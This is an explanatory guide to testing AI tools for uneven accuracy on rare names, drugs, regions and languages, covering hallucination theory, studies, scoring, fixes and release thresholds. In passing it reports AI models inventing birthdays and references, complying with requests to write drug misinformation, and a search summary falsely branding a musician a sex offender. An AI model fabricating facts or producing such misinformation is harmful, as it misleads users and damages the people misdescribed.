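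A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. The theorem assumes only a weaker version, in which answers that the model assigns more than a certain probability appear as often in its output as in the training text. Pretraining encourages this because it rewards accurate probabilities. But if the training text usually answers birthday questions with a date, a calibrated model will usually give a date too, even for people it has never seen.

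The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each answer is random and independent of the others, and that questions about each person are as common as in training. The last assumption gives famous people more weight in the error rate. The rate could be much higher on a test that asked about every person equally often.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to base models, and an assistant can avoid these errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent a fact, but it would not be calibrated. Post-training makes models somewhat more likely to abstain, but not reliably. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates.

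The bound also doesn't apply to a tool that retrieves answers from a database or the web, and it doesn't predict errors on facts that appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of published papers. Models make up paper titles too, so there must be other causes of error, such as limited capacity to store facts.

The theorem isn't about demographic groups, but it can illustrate how a gap between them might arise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the singleton rate for birthdays is 10% in group A and 30% in group B. If the theorem's conditions held within each group, a base model would get at least about 10% of group A's birthdays and 30% of group B's wrong. These are only minimums, so they don't guarantee a gap. The model might get 30% wrong in both groups because it failed to retain facts about group A from its training data. But Kalai and colleagues also prove that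 a calibrated model can come close to the minimum, so a very good base model could have a gap of about 20 percentage points. If post-training then taught it to abstain whenever it would have guessed, group B would get fewer answers than group A instead of more wrong ones.

### How accuracy rises with exposure

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered more accurately when more training documents mentioned the subject, as *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Mallen and colleagues found the same year that models' memory was reliable only for popular subjects.

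Smith and colleagues tested 38 models, including recent ones, by asking each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored the references from 0 to 1 for authenticity and relevance. For 37 of the models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more published work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

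DeepSeek's problem is less general than those two topics suggest. Across all 24 topics, the correlation between its scores and the amount of published work was only 0.02, because it did well on nearly everything. The rural topic also had just 32 works in the database that the researchers used, so ten good references would be hard for anyone to recall. The effect of missing knowledge is clearer in the weakest models. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames as first authors in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. It filled the gaps with common names, which is consistent with the preference for probable outputs.

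A model may also answer a question about someone correctly under one name but not another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Changes in spelling or punctuation affected the answers less than pseudonyms and abbreviations did.

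For ten of the models, Nishida and colleagues could estimate how often each name appeared in the training text. When a question used the subject's usual name, total mentions under all names predicted accuracy better than mentions of that name alone. This suggests that models can use what they learned about a subject under one name to answer questions that use another, but the correlations were weak, at 0.10 to 0.20 after adjusting for mentions of the name in the question. This may work less well for people who have changed their name or use several romanized spellings, so a test should include questions about them under each name.

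Testers who can't count a person's mentions in the training data often use Wikipedia page views instead. Page views can separate famous people from obscure ones but can't rank the obscure ones. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt counted mentions in Dolma, the 7.4 trillion tokens of text behind the open OLMo models, for *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026). Across 400 people, half very rare in the text and half very common, the correlation between mentions and page views was 0.82. Among the 200 rare people alone, it was 0.003.

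The paper's main result concerns how OLMo ranks people by popularity, not whether its facts are right. When the larger model judged which of two people was more popular, its rankings followed the training counts closely across all 400 people (0.84) but only weakly among the rare ones (0.14). The overall figure is high partly because the people were chosen from the two extremes.

Some evidence counts against a simple link between obscurity and error. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) checked a large collection of facts that GPT-4.1 had listed from memory. About 75% were true, and accuracy had little to do with how visible the subject was on the web. However, the audit covered only facts that GPT-4.1 had produced itself, which may be the ones it gets right most often, whereas users of a public tool choose their own questions. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) had Llama 3.1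 70B write biographies of people chosen in advance, and the claims about the rarest people were substantially less accurate than those about common ones.

### Differences by country, language and gender

Models have long answered questions about some regions less accurately than questions about others. According to *Place Matters* (2025), Moayeri and colleagues asked the same questions about different countries and found consistent disparities between sub-Saharan Africa and North America. *ListQA* (2026), a newer test made up of questions whose answers are lists, found that every model family tested scored lowest on African and Asian subjects.

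Unequal coverage in training text is a likely cause. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the text used to train OLMo 2. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, and most appeared far less. But most models in *ListQA* did better on South America than on any other region outside the United States, and the amount of English text about South America doesn't obviously explain this result. The questions about South America might simply have been few or easy.

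A standard benchmark can easily miss such gaps. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, and found that 8.4% of them were about the Global South. About a third of those were about Colombia, including 117 on the founding dates of towns. The Global South questions about other countries made up 5.4% of the benchmark. If a model did 20 points worse on these than on everything else, the gap would lower its overall score by only about 1 point.

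The language of the question matters too. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), 41% of a model's claims in English biographies were correct, compared with 27% in Hindi ones. The gap can be smaller in other models and tasks. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), Gemma4 31B answered between 57% and 67% of questions correctly in each of ten languages, and English was not always the best. To find out whether an assistant lacks a fact or just can't retrieve it in one language, a tester can ask about the same facts in every language, as *PolyFact* (2026) does in twelve. If the assistant gives a Bengali novelist's birthplace correctly in English but not in Bengali, it has the fact but can't retrieve it in Bengali.

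There is less evidence on whether the subject's gender affects accuracy. The audit of GPT-4.1's facts reports a strong bias toward English-speaking countries and a tendency to assert female gender more often. These findings describe which facts the model produces, not whether its facts about women are less accurate than its facts about men. A tester who needs to know that should compare women and men with the same occupation and similar numbers of mentions, and also report the unadjusted gap.

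### Drug names and medical codes

Drugs are a useful comparison because the same drug can have two names, one much more common than the other. Sertraline and Zoloft are the same antidepressant, so a model's answer about its side effects should not depend on which name the patient uses. Gallifant and colleagues tested swaps between brand and generic names in 2024. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that the form of a drug's name can affect a model's behavior.

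A model that can match two names for the same drug can still fail to use that link in another task. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that five models, including GPT-4, matched generic and brand names almost perfectly. But when asked to write misinformation that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs, the three GPT models complied in all 50 cases. The paper's preprint explains that the 50 drugs came from five frequency ranges in open training text, so the sample was not limited to the best-known ones. The models are old, but the test is a reminder that a matching quiz alone can overstate how well a tool will handle a patient's question.

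Current chatbots also use the name Zoloft more often with patients than with clinicians. Of the answers in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) that mentioned sertraline or Zoloft, 35% of those to patients used the brand name, compared with 17% of those to clinicians. A tool tested only with clinicians' wording might therefore behave differently with patients.

Brand names of drugs can be harder for models to recognize than generic names. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* tested two specialized models on terms outside their vocabulary. After adjusting for length, the odds of a correct answer were 47% lower for brand names than for generic names in one model and 65% lower in the other. If the first model got 90% of generic names right, it would get about 83% of comparable brand names right. This may be because generic names share standard endings, while brand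 names are often arbitrary.

Those endings cause a different kind of error. Mo and colleagues gave ten models invented names such as "dimicillin", which has the ending of a real antibiotic. The models often treated these drugs as real and described what they did. The test also included nonsense words such as "dimiglimto", which the models accepted less often. The researchers used such comparisons to estimate how much of a model's response to a real drug comes from its ending:

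Ending's share = (P(dimicillin) − P(dimiglimto)) / (P(ampicillin) − P(dimiglimto))

P is the probability that the model picks ampicillin's definition when given a particular name. If P were 0.7 for dimicillin, 0.2 for dimiglimto and 0.9 for ampicillin (invented numbers), the ending "-cillin" would account for 71% of the response.

Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the name's ending for 206 of 653 real drugs and on the full name for 157. For another 250, its response was not reliably different from its response to nonsense. Larger models may have learned about more of these drugs, but some, including Gemini models, relied on the endings of invented names even more than small models did.

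A model can usually guess a drug's class from the ending of its name, just as "-opoulos" suggests a Greek surname, but it can't guess the drug's dose or interactions that way. Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes gave one drug the properties of another with the same ending. A test should therefore include questions whose answers differ between drugs in the same class. It should also include some invented drugs, for which the right response is that the tool can't find them.

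Medical codes combine patterns and arbitrary facts in the same way. The first characters of an ICD-10 diagnosis code indicate a broad group of illnesses, but a model has to remember or look up the rest. For a rare disease, it may produce a correctly formatted code for another illness. The tester should draw codes from several frequency bands and count wrong codes that don't exist separately from those that belong to other illnesses. Codes for other illnesses are more dangerous because a format check won't catch them.

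### People who share a name

A model is likely to have no information about a person with a rare name, and when the name is common, it is likely to have information about someone else who shares it. A little-known person with the same name as a celebrity has both problems, because few texts mention that person and thousands of texts containing the name are about the celebrity.

Search doesn't remove this danger. In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after reading a Google AI summary that falsely described MacIsaac as a sex offender. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that the summary had mixed MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same last name. According to iNFOnews, the claims came from online articles about the other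 man, so the search found real pages but the summary applied them to the wrong person. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case in July, 105.9 The Region (2026) reports.

MacIsaac, an award-winning musician with a long public record, could get the error corrected, but someone without such a record might never learn why an employer or landlord had lost interest.

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested how models distinguish namesakes in sources on the Mongol world. In five cases, two different people had exactly the same name. None of five models got any of these right from the names alone, because identical names contain nothing to distinguish the people. With evidence from the sources, such as dates and family relations, a model called Sol got four right and abstained on the fifth. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how to build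 a test. Testers can ask each question twice, first with only the name and then with a detail that identifies the person. The tool is guessing if it answers the first version without asking which person the user means.

Namesakes can also cause gaps in accuracy between groups. Where a few surnames cover much of a population, as in Korea and Vietnam, more people share a full name, especially when names are written in Latin letters without the distinctions made in the original script. Balancing the test by name frequency would miss this problem, so the tester should also record how many people with public records share each name.

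### Scoring right, wrong and abstained answers

Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 75% sure can then expect 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as for abstaining.

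The tester should still report the three outcomes separately, because a single score can hide who gets no answer. In the example below, the tester asks 100 questions about each of two groups, with the tool's search function off and then on. (The numbers are invented.)

| Group and setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
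| A, no search | 70 | 20 | 10 | 78% | 10 |
| B, no search | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% | 0 |
| A, search | 88 | 8 | 4 | 92% | 64 |
| B, search | 72 | 20 | 8 | 78% | 12 |

Without search, the tool is almost equally accurate for both groups when it answers, and it gives fewer wrong answers about group B. But it abstains four times as often on group B. With search, the tool answers more questions correctly for both groups, though its wrong answers about group B rise from 15 to 20. The tester should read those wrong answers to see whether the tool found nothing and guessed, or found someone else with the same name.

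Real systems show the same trade-off. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) used a service called Genderize to infer gender from 10,000 names. Telling the service that the names were from China raised its accuracy on the names it labeled from 70% to 74%, but it labeled only 50% of them, down from 79%. The share of all names labeled correctly therefore fell from about 56% to 37%. In *Truth in Contrast*, one kind of fine-tuning raised the accuracy of claims in Hindi biographies from 27% to 34%, but reduced the average number of correct claims per biography from 3.2 to 1.1.

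Models may also abstain more often on questions about some countries than others. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) reports that Llama-3 8B refused more often on questions about parts of the Global South. This is weak evidence, because the model is small and old and the audit did not check whether the model's answers were right.

The questions should suit the tool. For a city council's assistant, they might cover councillors, local artists and historical figures, along with some invented people about whom any specific answer is wrong. Questions about private individuals need a separate rule, since giving someone's correct home address may be worse than giving a wrong one.

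The answer key needs as much care as the questions. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested how well models recalled scholars' coauthors and found one regional pattern when it checked answers against Google Scholar but not when it used another database, OpenAlex. If the reference source has poor records for one group, the tester may mark correct answers about that group as wrong.

A lenient judge can hide a gap instead. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a test of search tools on little-known politicians, has a language model sort each claim into true, likely true, uncertain or false. The judge must choose "likely true" when the evidence is thin or ambiguous. Thin evidence is most common for the least-known people, so this rule could inflate the scores for claims about them. Unsupported claims should have their own category, and a person should check a sample of them from each group.

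## Reducing the gap and testing again

The right fix depends on what causes the errors. A patient list can help a telephone tool choose Karolyn over Carolyn, but it can't supply a local artist's birth date to a city council's assistant.

| Where it acts | Fix | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Spelling, read-back, stored corrections | The sound leaves the spelling open | Callers' time |
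| Input | A list of likely names | The prior for a rare name is too low | False matches |
| Input | Retrieved records | The model never learned the fact | No help where no record exists |
| Output | Abstaining or passing the case to a person | The tool guesses when it is unsure | Fewer answers and longer waits |
| Model | More training examples, new tokens, a larger model | The model has seen the name too rarely, or splits it | Expense, and sometimes damage to other abilities |

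### Read-back, spelling and stored corrections

Asking the caller to confirm the spelling can correct an error whatever caused it, because the answer is new evidence. The tool has to read the name back letter by letter, because "Carolyn" and "Karolyn" sound the same and a caller named Karolyn would say yes to either.

In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) had four voice systems collect names, addresses, codes and other values from simulated callers. Requiring the systems to spell or read back each value and confirm it raised the share recorded exactly right by 15 to 37 percentage points, compared with letting them decide when to check. It also added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

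When the systems chose which values to check, only 24% to 37% of the wrong values they checked ended up right. They checked unfamiliar values more often, but no system checked more often when the caller had the voice it handled worst. A fixed rule to check every name is therefore safer than leaving the choice to the system.

Results may be worse with real callers, because the simulated callers always spelled accurately. The tool can also make mistakes when it reads details back. *EVA-Bench* (2026) describes a system that read the code ZKLX8E aloud as ZKLXIE, which could lead a caller to reject a correct record.

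Storing the correction saves the caller from spelling the name again. The simplest method replaces the wrong text whenever it recurs, but a recognizer may make a different mistake next time. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Huber and Waibel, 2025) gives the example of "Lottia", which came out first as "Lodea" and then as "Latia". The paper's method makes the recognizer write "Lottia" for anything that sounds like "Lodea". On 94 rare words that the recognizer kept missing, this method cut the error rate from 82.8% to 30.6% with one stored correction per word, while simple replacement cut it to 46.2%.

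The method can cause false matches when the wrong output is a common word. If one caller corrects Carolyn to Karolyn and the tool applies this to everyone, it will misspell the name of every caller called Carolyn. The clinic should store the correction in that one caller's record instead.

### Lists of likely names

Giving a recognizer a list of words to expect, which engineers call contextual biasing, raises the prior for those words. In the earlier phone-line example, the prior favored the common name C by 500 to 1, and the noisy recording favored the rare name R by only 50 to 1. If a list makes R 100 times likelier, the prior favors C by only 5 to 1, and the combined odds favor R by 10 to 1. But if the list makes R 100,000 times likelier, the prior favors R by 200 to 1, and the recognizer writes R even when a caller named C is on the noisy line. If both names are on the list and get the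 same boost, the prior still favors C by 500 to 1, and the recognizer needs other information, such as a date of birth.

*How to Recognize New Words* compares two ways of giving Whisper a list of words. One adds layers that detect whether any listed word is relevant. The other gives each listed word its own temporary token, so the model can write a name in one step instead of piecing it together from several tokens. On YouTube clips, the temporary tokens cut the error rate on rare words from 48.1% to 5.7% when the list contained only the rare words in the clip, and to 6.7% when it also contained 250 irrelevant words.

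A list can harm people whose names are not on it. In recordings of company earnings calls, the error rate on rare words was 18.7% without a list. With 250 irrelevant words on the list, the temporary-token method had an error rate of 11.2% if the right word was also there and 29.0% if it wasn't, mostly because the recognizer inserted listed words that nobody had said. Suppose that these rates apply to a clinic whose list contains 95% of group A's surnames and 70% of group B's. (The percentages of surnames are invented.)

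- Group A's error rate: 0.95 × 11.2% + 0.05 × 29.0% = 12.1%
- Group B's error rate: 0.70 × 11.2% + 0.30 × 29.0% = 16.5%

Both groups do better than before, but the list created a gap of 4.4 points where there was none. If the list contained fewer than about 58% of a group's surnames, that group would do worse than with no list. The other method would create a gap of only 2.5 points, because its error rate on words missing from the list was 22.0%.

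Long lists cause problems in some systems. In *LaSR* (2026), a list of 2,000 terms reduced errors on technical terms but raised the overall word error rate from 6.25% to 9.33%, while a list of 1,000 reduced both. By contrast, an irrelevant list raised the word error rate by only 0.06 points in *Lightweight Prompt Biasing for Contextualized End-to-End ASR Systems* (2025). *BR-ASR* (Gong, Lv and colleagues, 2025) handles lists of up to 200,000 entries by first retrieving the few that best match the recording.

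Putting the list in a general model's prompt may do much less. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) gave two commercial models the names, biographies and local vocabulary for a set of old interview tapes. With OpenAI's model, the median word error rate rose by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero, although recognition of complete phrases from the list improved slightly. The difference between the two models was about 18 points.

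The order of names in a prompt can matter too. *How to Recognize New Words* found that speech models did better on words near the start of the list, so an alphabetical list could favor Adams over Zhang.

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) reports that lists cut word error rate by 30% on a multilingual benchmark, but it gives no results by group. In its example, a list of 18 names changed "Oif" to Aoife and "Societal" to Xochitl. It also changed Sean to Shaun, because only Shaun was on the list. Someone named Sean in the same meeting would probably have their name misspelled.

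### Retrieved records

Retrieval gives an assistant text that contains the answer, so it no longer has to rely on what the model learned in training. But the search can also have a frequency bias. Many search tools convert the question and each document into lists of numbers and look for the closest match, which works less well for names that were rare in training. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the birthplace of Pope John XIX that returned a page about a different church leader, John X of Antioch.

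Zhang and colleagues trained a search tool on extra questions about rare subjects, then tested it with GPT-3.5, an old model. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Search method | Rare subjects | Frequent subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 50.3% | 27.6 points |
| Standard | 29.7% | 52.7% | 23.0 points |
| Word matching | 30.5% | 42.6% | 12.1 points |
| Extra training on rare subjects | 41.4% | 52.1% | 10.7 points |

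Word matching narrowed the gap partly by making answers about frequent subjects worse. The extra training narrowed the gap almost entirely by improving answers about rare subjects, but it still failed on many names with unusual characters. Zhang and colleagues recommend word matching for those names.

Search can't help when the sources lack the information. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) examined 1,200 failures of a system that answers questions about pictures. In 26% of them, the subject was missing from the system's sources. In another 12%, the information was there but the search missed it. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can partly predict which entries a search tool will miss, and make them easier to find by adding explanatory text.

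### Abstaining or passing the case to a person

A tool can decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. This prevents some errors, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the differences in accuracy between groups. It can also lower accuracy for some groups on the questions the tool still answers.

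A tool that abstains when its confidence is low can also deny answers to some groups more often than others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that a tool answers all groups equally often at every threshold only if its confidence scores are statistically independent of group. If its scores are lower for rare names, a group with more rare names will usually get fewer answers.

*Who Gets Counted?* gives an example from a different task, guessing voters' race from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled only half of the voters and was right about 89% of those. It left 75% of Black voters unlabeled, compared with 68% of white, 29% of Asian and 18% of Hispanic voters. Some voters went unlabeled because Haiku refused to guess anyone's race, so these figures don't predict how often a clinic's tool would abstain. Haiku also tended to skip hard names. It labeled 62% of the voters whom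 a simple surname-based tool got right and 31% of those the tool got wrong.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tried this with groups of questions rather than people. On one benchmark, two models kept every group's error rate within a set limit, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, one of the two models answered no questions.

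Passing uncertain cases to a person is better than refusing them, as long as someone is available. This replaces some errors with delays, so the tester should report each group's handover rate and waiting time along with its final error rate.

### Changes to the model

Adding training examples addresses the cause most directly, but it may not help with names missing from those examples. The synthetic street-name clips described earlier helped mainly with the streets they contained, and adding copies of training questions with other names swapped in did little to change BERT's behavior.

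Extra training can also damage other abilities. In *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector*, Jing, Gong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper to translate Chinese speech containing ten rare terms, such as "Avignon". The model became much better at translating sentences with those terms, but could no longer transcribe Chinese. Blending the fine-tuned model with the original largely prevented this damage in most cases.

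A new tokenizer could keep more names whole, but the model would need further training to use the new tokens. No one seems to have measured how such a change affects errors on names. The temporary tokens for listed words are the nearest substitute.

A larger model often makes fewer errors, but size alone is not a reliable fix. In *KeyASRBench*, Wei and Zhao (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3-ASR on names, products and technical terms. The larger one, with nearly three times as many parameters, cut the error rate from 33.8% to 24.9%. But in *How to Recognize New Words*, a 30-billion-parameter model had a word error rate of 22.6% on earnings calls, compared with 13.5% for a version of Whisper one twentieth the size.

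### Lower average error and a smaller gap

Few studies report results by demographic group, but four of the studies above compare easier cases with harder ones. In each pair of error rates in the table, the first is for the easier cases.

| Fix | Cases compared | Errors before | Errors after | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required checking (Ray and Barres) | Easy and hard values | 36.0%, 55.7% | 12.7%, 28.7% | 19.7 to 16.0 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
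| List of 1,000 terms (*LaSR*) | Basic and hard terms | 12.7%, 32.7% | 9.4%, 25.0% | 20.1 to 15.6 | 2.6 to 2.7 |
| Retrieval trained on rare subjects (Zhang and colleagues) | Frequent and rare subjects | 49.7%, 77.3% | 47.9%, 58.6% | 27.6 to 10.7 | 1.6 to 1.2 |
| Larger recognizer (Wei and Zhao) | English and Chinese | 22.2%, 43.8% | 14.9%, 33.5% | 21.6 to 18.6 | 2.0 to 2.3 |

The gap narrowed every time, but the ratio fell only for retrieval, probably because the extra training concentrated on rare subjects. The ratio rises whenever errors fall by a larger proportion in easy cases than in hard ones. For example, required checking removed 65% of the errors on easy values and 48% on hard ones.

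The same thing can happen between groups of people. Suppose that 20% of group A's callers and 60% of group B's have names as difficult as Ray and Barres's hard values, and that the groups are the same size. (These percentages are invented.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's error rate | 39.9% | 15.9% |
| Group B's error rate | 47.8% | 22.3% |
| Overall error rate | 43.9% | 19.1% |
| Gap | 7.9 points | 6.4 points |
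| Ratio | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The fix is worth keeping because it more than halves group B's errors. But group B's share of all errors rises from 54% to 58%, which a supplier would hide by reporting only the overall error rate.

### Retesting on unseen names

A developer who keeps adjusting a tool and testing it on the same names will end up fitting it to those names. Jing and colleagues tested their model on new sentences, but with the same ten terms it had trained on, so their results don't show whether it would recognize a new term. The solved example in the redaction tests had a similar weakness.

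A fair retest needs names that played no part in the repair:

1. Before choosing a fix, divide the names in each cell of the frequency grid at random into a development set and a held-out set. Keep similar spellings, such as Emily and Emilee, in the same set.
2. Use only the development set to write instructions, set thresholds and create training examples. *TurboBias 2.0* (2026) similarly chooses its settings on one set of recordings and reports results on another.
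3. Put the held-out names in new sentences, read by new speakers.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same held-out names, and run each version several times. When Ray and Barres ran one system three times, its overall success rate stayed between 74.5% and 77.0%, but 86 of the 200 tasks changed outcome at least once.
5. If the fix uses a list, make it as long as the office's real one, and report names on and off the list separately. A held-out name may be on the list if the office would have it there, but the developer must not use it to tune the system.
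6. Retest common names and the tool's other tasks, in case the fix has damaged them.

Comparing the two versions name by name shows whether the improvement could be due to chance. In an invented example, each version handles the same 500 held-out names from group B once. The new version corrects 40 names the old one got wrong but misspells 15 the old one got right. It therefore makes 25 fewer errors, which lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the names whose results changed, gives (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 11.4. This is well above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. To test whether the gap has narrowed, the tester can bootstrap the change in the gap, keeping each name's old and new results together.

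If the retest fails, the developer will want to study the errors. Doing so turns the held-out names into development names, so the next retest needs a new held-out set.

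## Deciding whether to release the tool

Even after repairs, a tool will get some names wrong, so the clinic has to decide whether it is good enough to release. The overall error rate is a poor guide. Suppose the tool still gets 2% of common names and 10% of rare ones wrong. Group A makes up 80% of callers, and a fifth of its members have rare names. Group B makes up the other 20%, and three fifths of its members have rare names. The overall error rate is then 4.2%, which looks acceptable even though the rate for callers with rare names is 10%.

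Callers whose names the tool misspells often can't report the error, because they never see the transcript. A caller may hear only that the clinic has no record of her. The clinic may then open a second record that lacks her allergies and send the misspelled name to a hospital. The strongest reason to test before release is that withdrawing the tool later would prevent new errors but wouldn't correct those already in patients' records.

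### Objections to testing first

The next version of the model might solve the problem, as a supplier may argue. The newest models in the redaction tests found far more of the difficult names than earlier ones did. But on the cipher, o1 made fewer errors than GPT-4 without narrowing the gap between probable and improbable answers. Each new version is worth testing, and callers will be using the current one in the meantime.

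Monitoring after launch may not reveal the problem, because many errors may never lead to a complaint. As an invented example, suppose that a clinic gets 1,000 calls a week, 2% of callers have rare names, the tool gets 10% of those names wrong, and one in ten of these errors leads to a complaint. After a year, the clinic will have about 104 wrong records but only about ten complaints, mixed in with complaints about other things. Similarly, a strict test of the prosecutors' redaction tool found a much higher failure rate than the offices reported.

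Cost is a more serious objection for a small office. Recording 1,500 names at 20 seconds each takes a little over eight hours, which costs about $125 at the $15 an hour that the San Francisco researchers paid their speakers. Choosing the names, checking the clips and scoring the output will cost much more. A supplier can spread this cost by running the main test once for all its customers. Each office then only has to test its own telephone line and local names.

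Finally, the release decision concerns the service people get, and a wrong record does the same harm whatever caused it. A supplier may say that a gap caused by rarity is not discrimination, because the tool treats every rare name alike. That may be true of the mechanism, and it matters when choosing a repair, but the law does not always require intent. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general explained in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a group without justification. A gap is therefore not automatically unlawful, but an office would find it harder to justify if it had never tried reading names back to callers.

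### Setting a threshold

A release threshold should depend on how much harm an error does and how often someone corrects it in time:

Average cost of an error = share caught × cost if caught + share missed × cost if missed

Highest acceptable error rate = acceptable cost per call ÷ average cost of an error

The table compares a misspelled name on a restaurant booking with a wrong street name in an emergency call. One point of cost equals a minute of a caller's time, and both services accept an average cost of 0.2 points per call. (The numbers are invented.)

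| | Restaurant booking | Emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in time | 95% | 90% |
| Cost of a caught error | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of a missed error | 60 | 10,000 |
| Average cost of an error | 3.95 | 1,045 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 5.1% | 0.02% |

The restaurant can tolerate about one error in 20 calls, because the host can usually find the booking by its time or telephone number. The emergency service can tolerate about one in 5,200. To show with 95% confidence that a tool meets that standard, a tester would need to run it on nearly 16,000 different street names without an error, and most cities have fewer names than that.

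The emergency service should therefore have dispatchers confirm every address and compare it with the telephone's location. If this catches 99% of errors, the average harm per error falls to 149.5 points and the acceptable error rate rises to 0.13%. About 2,200 correct names in a row would then be enough.

The threshold should apply to rare names separately, and to the upper end of the confidence interval. For the restaurant, testing about 60 rare names and finding no errors would be enough. Some callers may also need a stricter threshold because they are less likely to notice a mistake. If callers who are still learning English caught only 80% of the restaurant's errors, the acceptable error rate for them would be 1.6%.

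These calculations depend on value judgments, especially about how much harm a missed error does. The office should make those judgments before seeing the results, and consult people with rare names. It should also test the staff whom the tool would replace on the same recordings. If receptionists misspell 12% of rare names and the tool misspells 7%, rejecting the tool for missing a 5% threshold would leave callers with rare names worse off.

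### The test report and the decision

Someone who did not run the test should be able to judge the tool from the report, which needs to include:

1. The versions of the tool and its model, the settings, any list of names, and the test date.
2. The source of the test names, and whether "rare" means rare in text or having few bearers.
3. The number of names and the right, wrong, abstained and handed-over cases in each frequency band and group, with confidence intervals.
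4. The gap before adjustment, followed by the part that the mix of names explains.
5. The share of names that failed every time, with examples of the most harmful errors.
6. The threshold, who chose it and when.
7. The languages, accents, documents and telephone conditions that the test left out.

Many tools will pass in some conditions and fail in others, so the choice is rarely just between releasing and rejecting them.

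| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Every band meets the threshold | Release |
| Rare names fail, but pass when callers confirm the spelling | Release with confirmation for every caller |
| The tool fails in one language or on noisy lines | Release where it passed, and have staff answer the other calls |
| The test had too few rare names to tell | Run a pilot in which staff check every record |
| Rare names fail and nobody can catch the errors in time | Do not release |

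Names have to be confirmed with every caller, because a tool that writes Carolyn for Karolyn can't detect the mistake. There also have to be enough staff to answer the calls sent to them, or people with rare names will have long waits instead of wrong records.

### Monitoring after release

The clinic should check a random sample of calls each month against the callers' own spellings, with extra calls from people with rare names. It should group the calls into frequency bands by the correct name, not the tool's output. Otherwise a Karolyn recorded as Carolyn would count as a common name, and the error rate for rare names would look too low. The clinic should also track how often callers in each band have to repeat a spelling, reach a member of staff or hang up.

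It helps to decide in advance how many errors would trigger an investigation. In a sample of 200 calls from people with rare names, a tool with a true error rate of 5% would make 10 errors on average. It would make 17 or more only about 2% of the time, so 17 is a reasonable trigger.

Any change to the model, the instructions, the list of names or the telephone system needs a new test before callers use the changed version. The contract should require the supplier to announce these changes and keep the old version running until the clinic has compared the two. The clinic can reuse a fixed set of names to compare versions, but each new test also needs some names that weren't in earlier tests.

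### Testing a chat assistant on real conversations

Requests for advice from a chat assistant often have no single right answer, so a tester has to compare the answers that different names receive. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI on a very large scale in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. "First-person fairness" is their term for fairness toward the person using the chatbot, rather than toward people a tool ranks or judges. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

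The researchers took the first message from real chats, after software had removed personal details, and generated new answers with different user names stored in the chatbot's memory or settings. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without knowing which name had produced which. Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the pairs that reversed a stereotype:

Score = share of pairs showing a harmful stereotype − share showing its reverse

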